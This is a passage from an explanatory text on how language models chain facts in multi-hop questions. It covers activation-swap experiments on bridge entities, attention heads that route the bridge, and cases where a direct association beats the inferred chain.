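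The best evidence for a chain comes from changing the bridge directly, as in the Dallas experiment. Yao and colleagues asked models for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China. If later layers use the bridge, the answer should change to the renminbi. Across their questions, swaps like this produced the expected answer in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. Swapping the second relation, for example from currency to capital, worked in about 55% of cases. The later layers can use the bridge to determine the answer, but, as in the Dallas experiment, the swap may override a direct route.

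*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) separates chaining from general importance by looking for attention heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but not when the question names it. A head that only promotes capitals should matter in both cases, so this design would exclude it.

Some errors suggest that the chain and direct associations compete within one run. Shi tested models trained on a new fact by ordinary finetuning or by Yao and colleagues' method. In 25 to 56% of their errors on chained questions, these models answered with the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. They had completed the first step but gave its result as the answer instead of using it in the second step.

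Yao and colleagues give another example, the prompt "The country that the creator of Hamlet was a citizen of". The bridge is Shakespeare and the answer is England. The model ranked "England" first around layer 27 but finally answered "Denmark", where the play is set. It could reach Denmark through a direct association with Hamlet, but not through a chain that includes Shakespeare. This single case fits a sum in which the association outweighed the chain.
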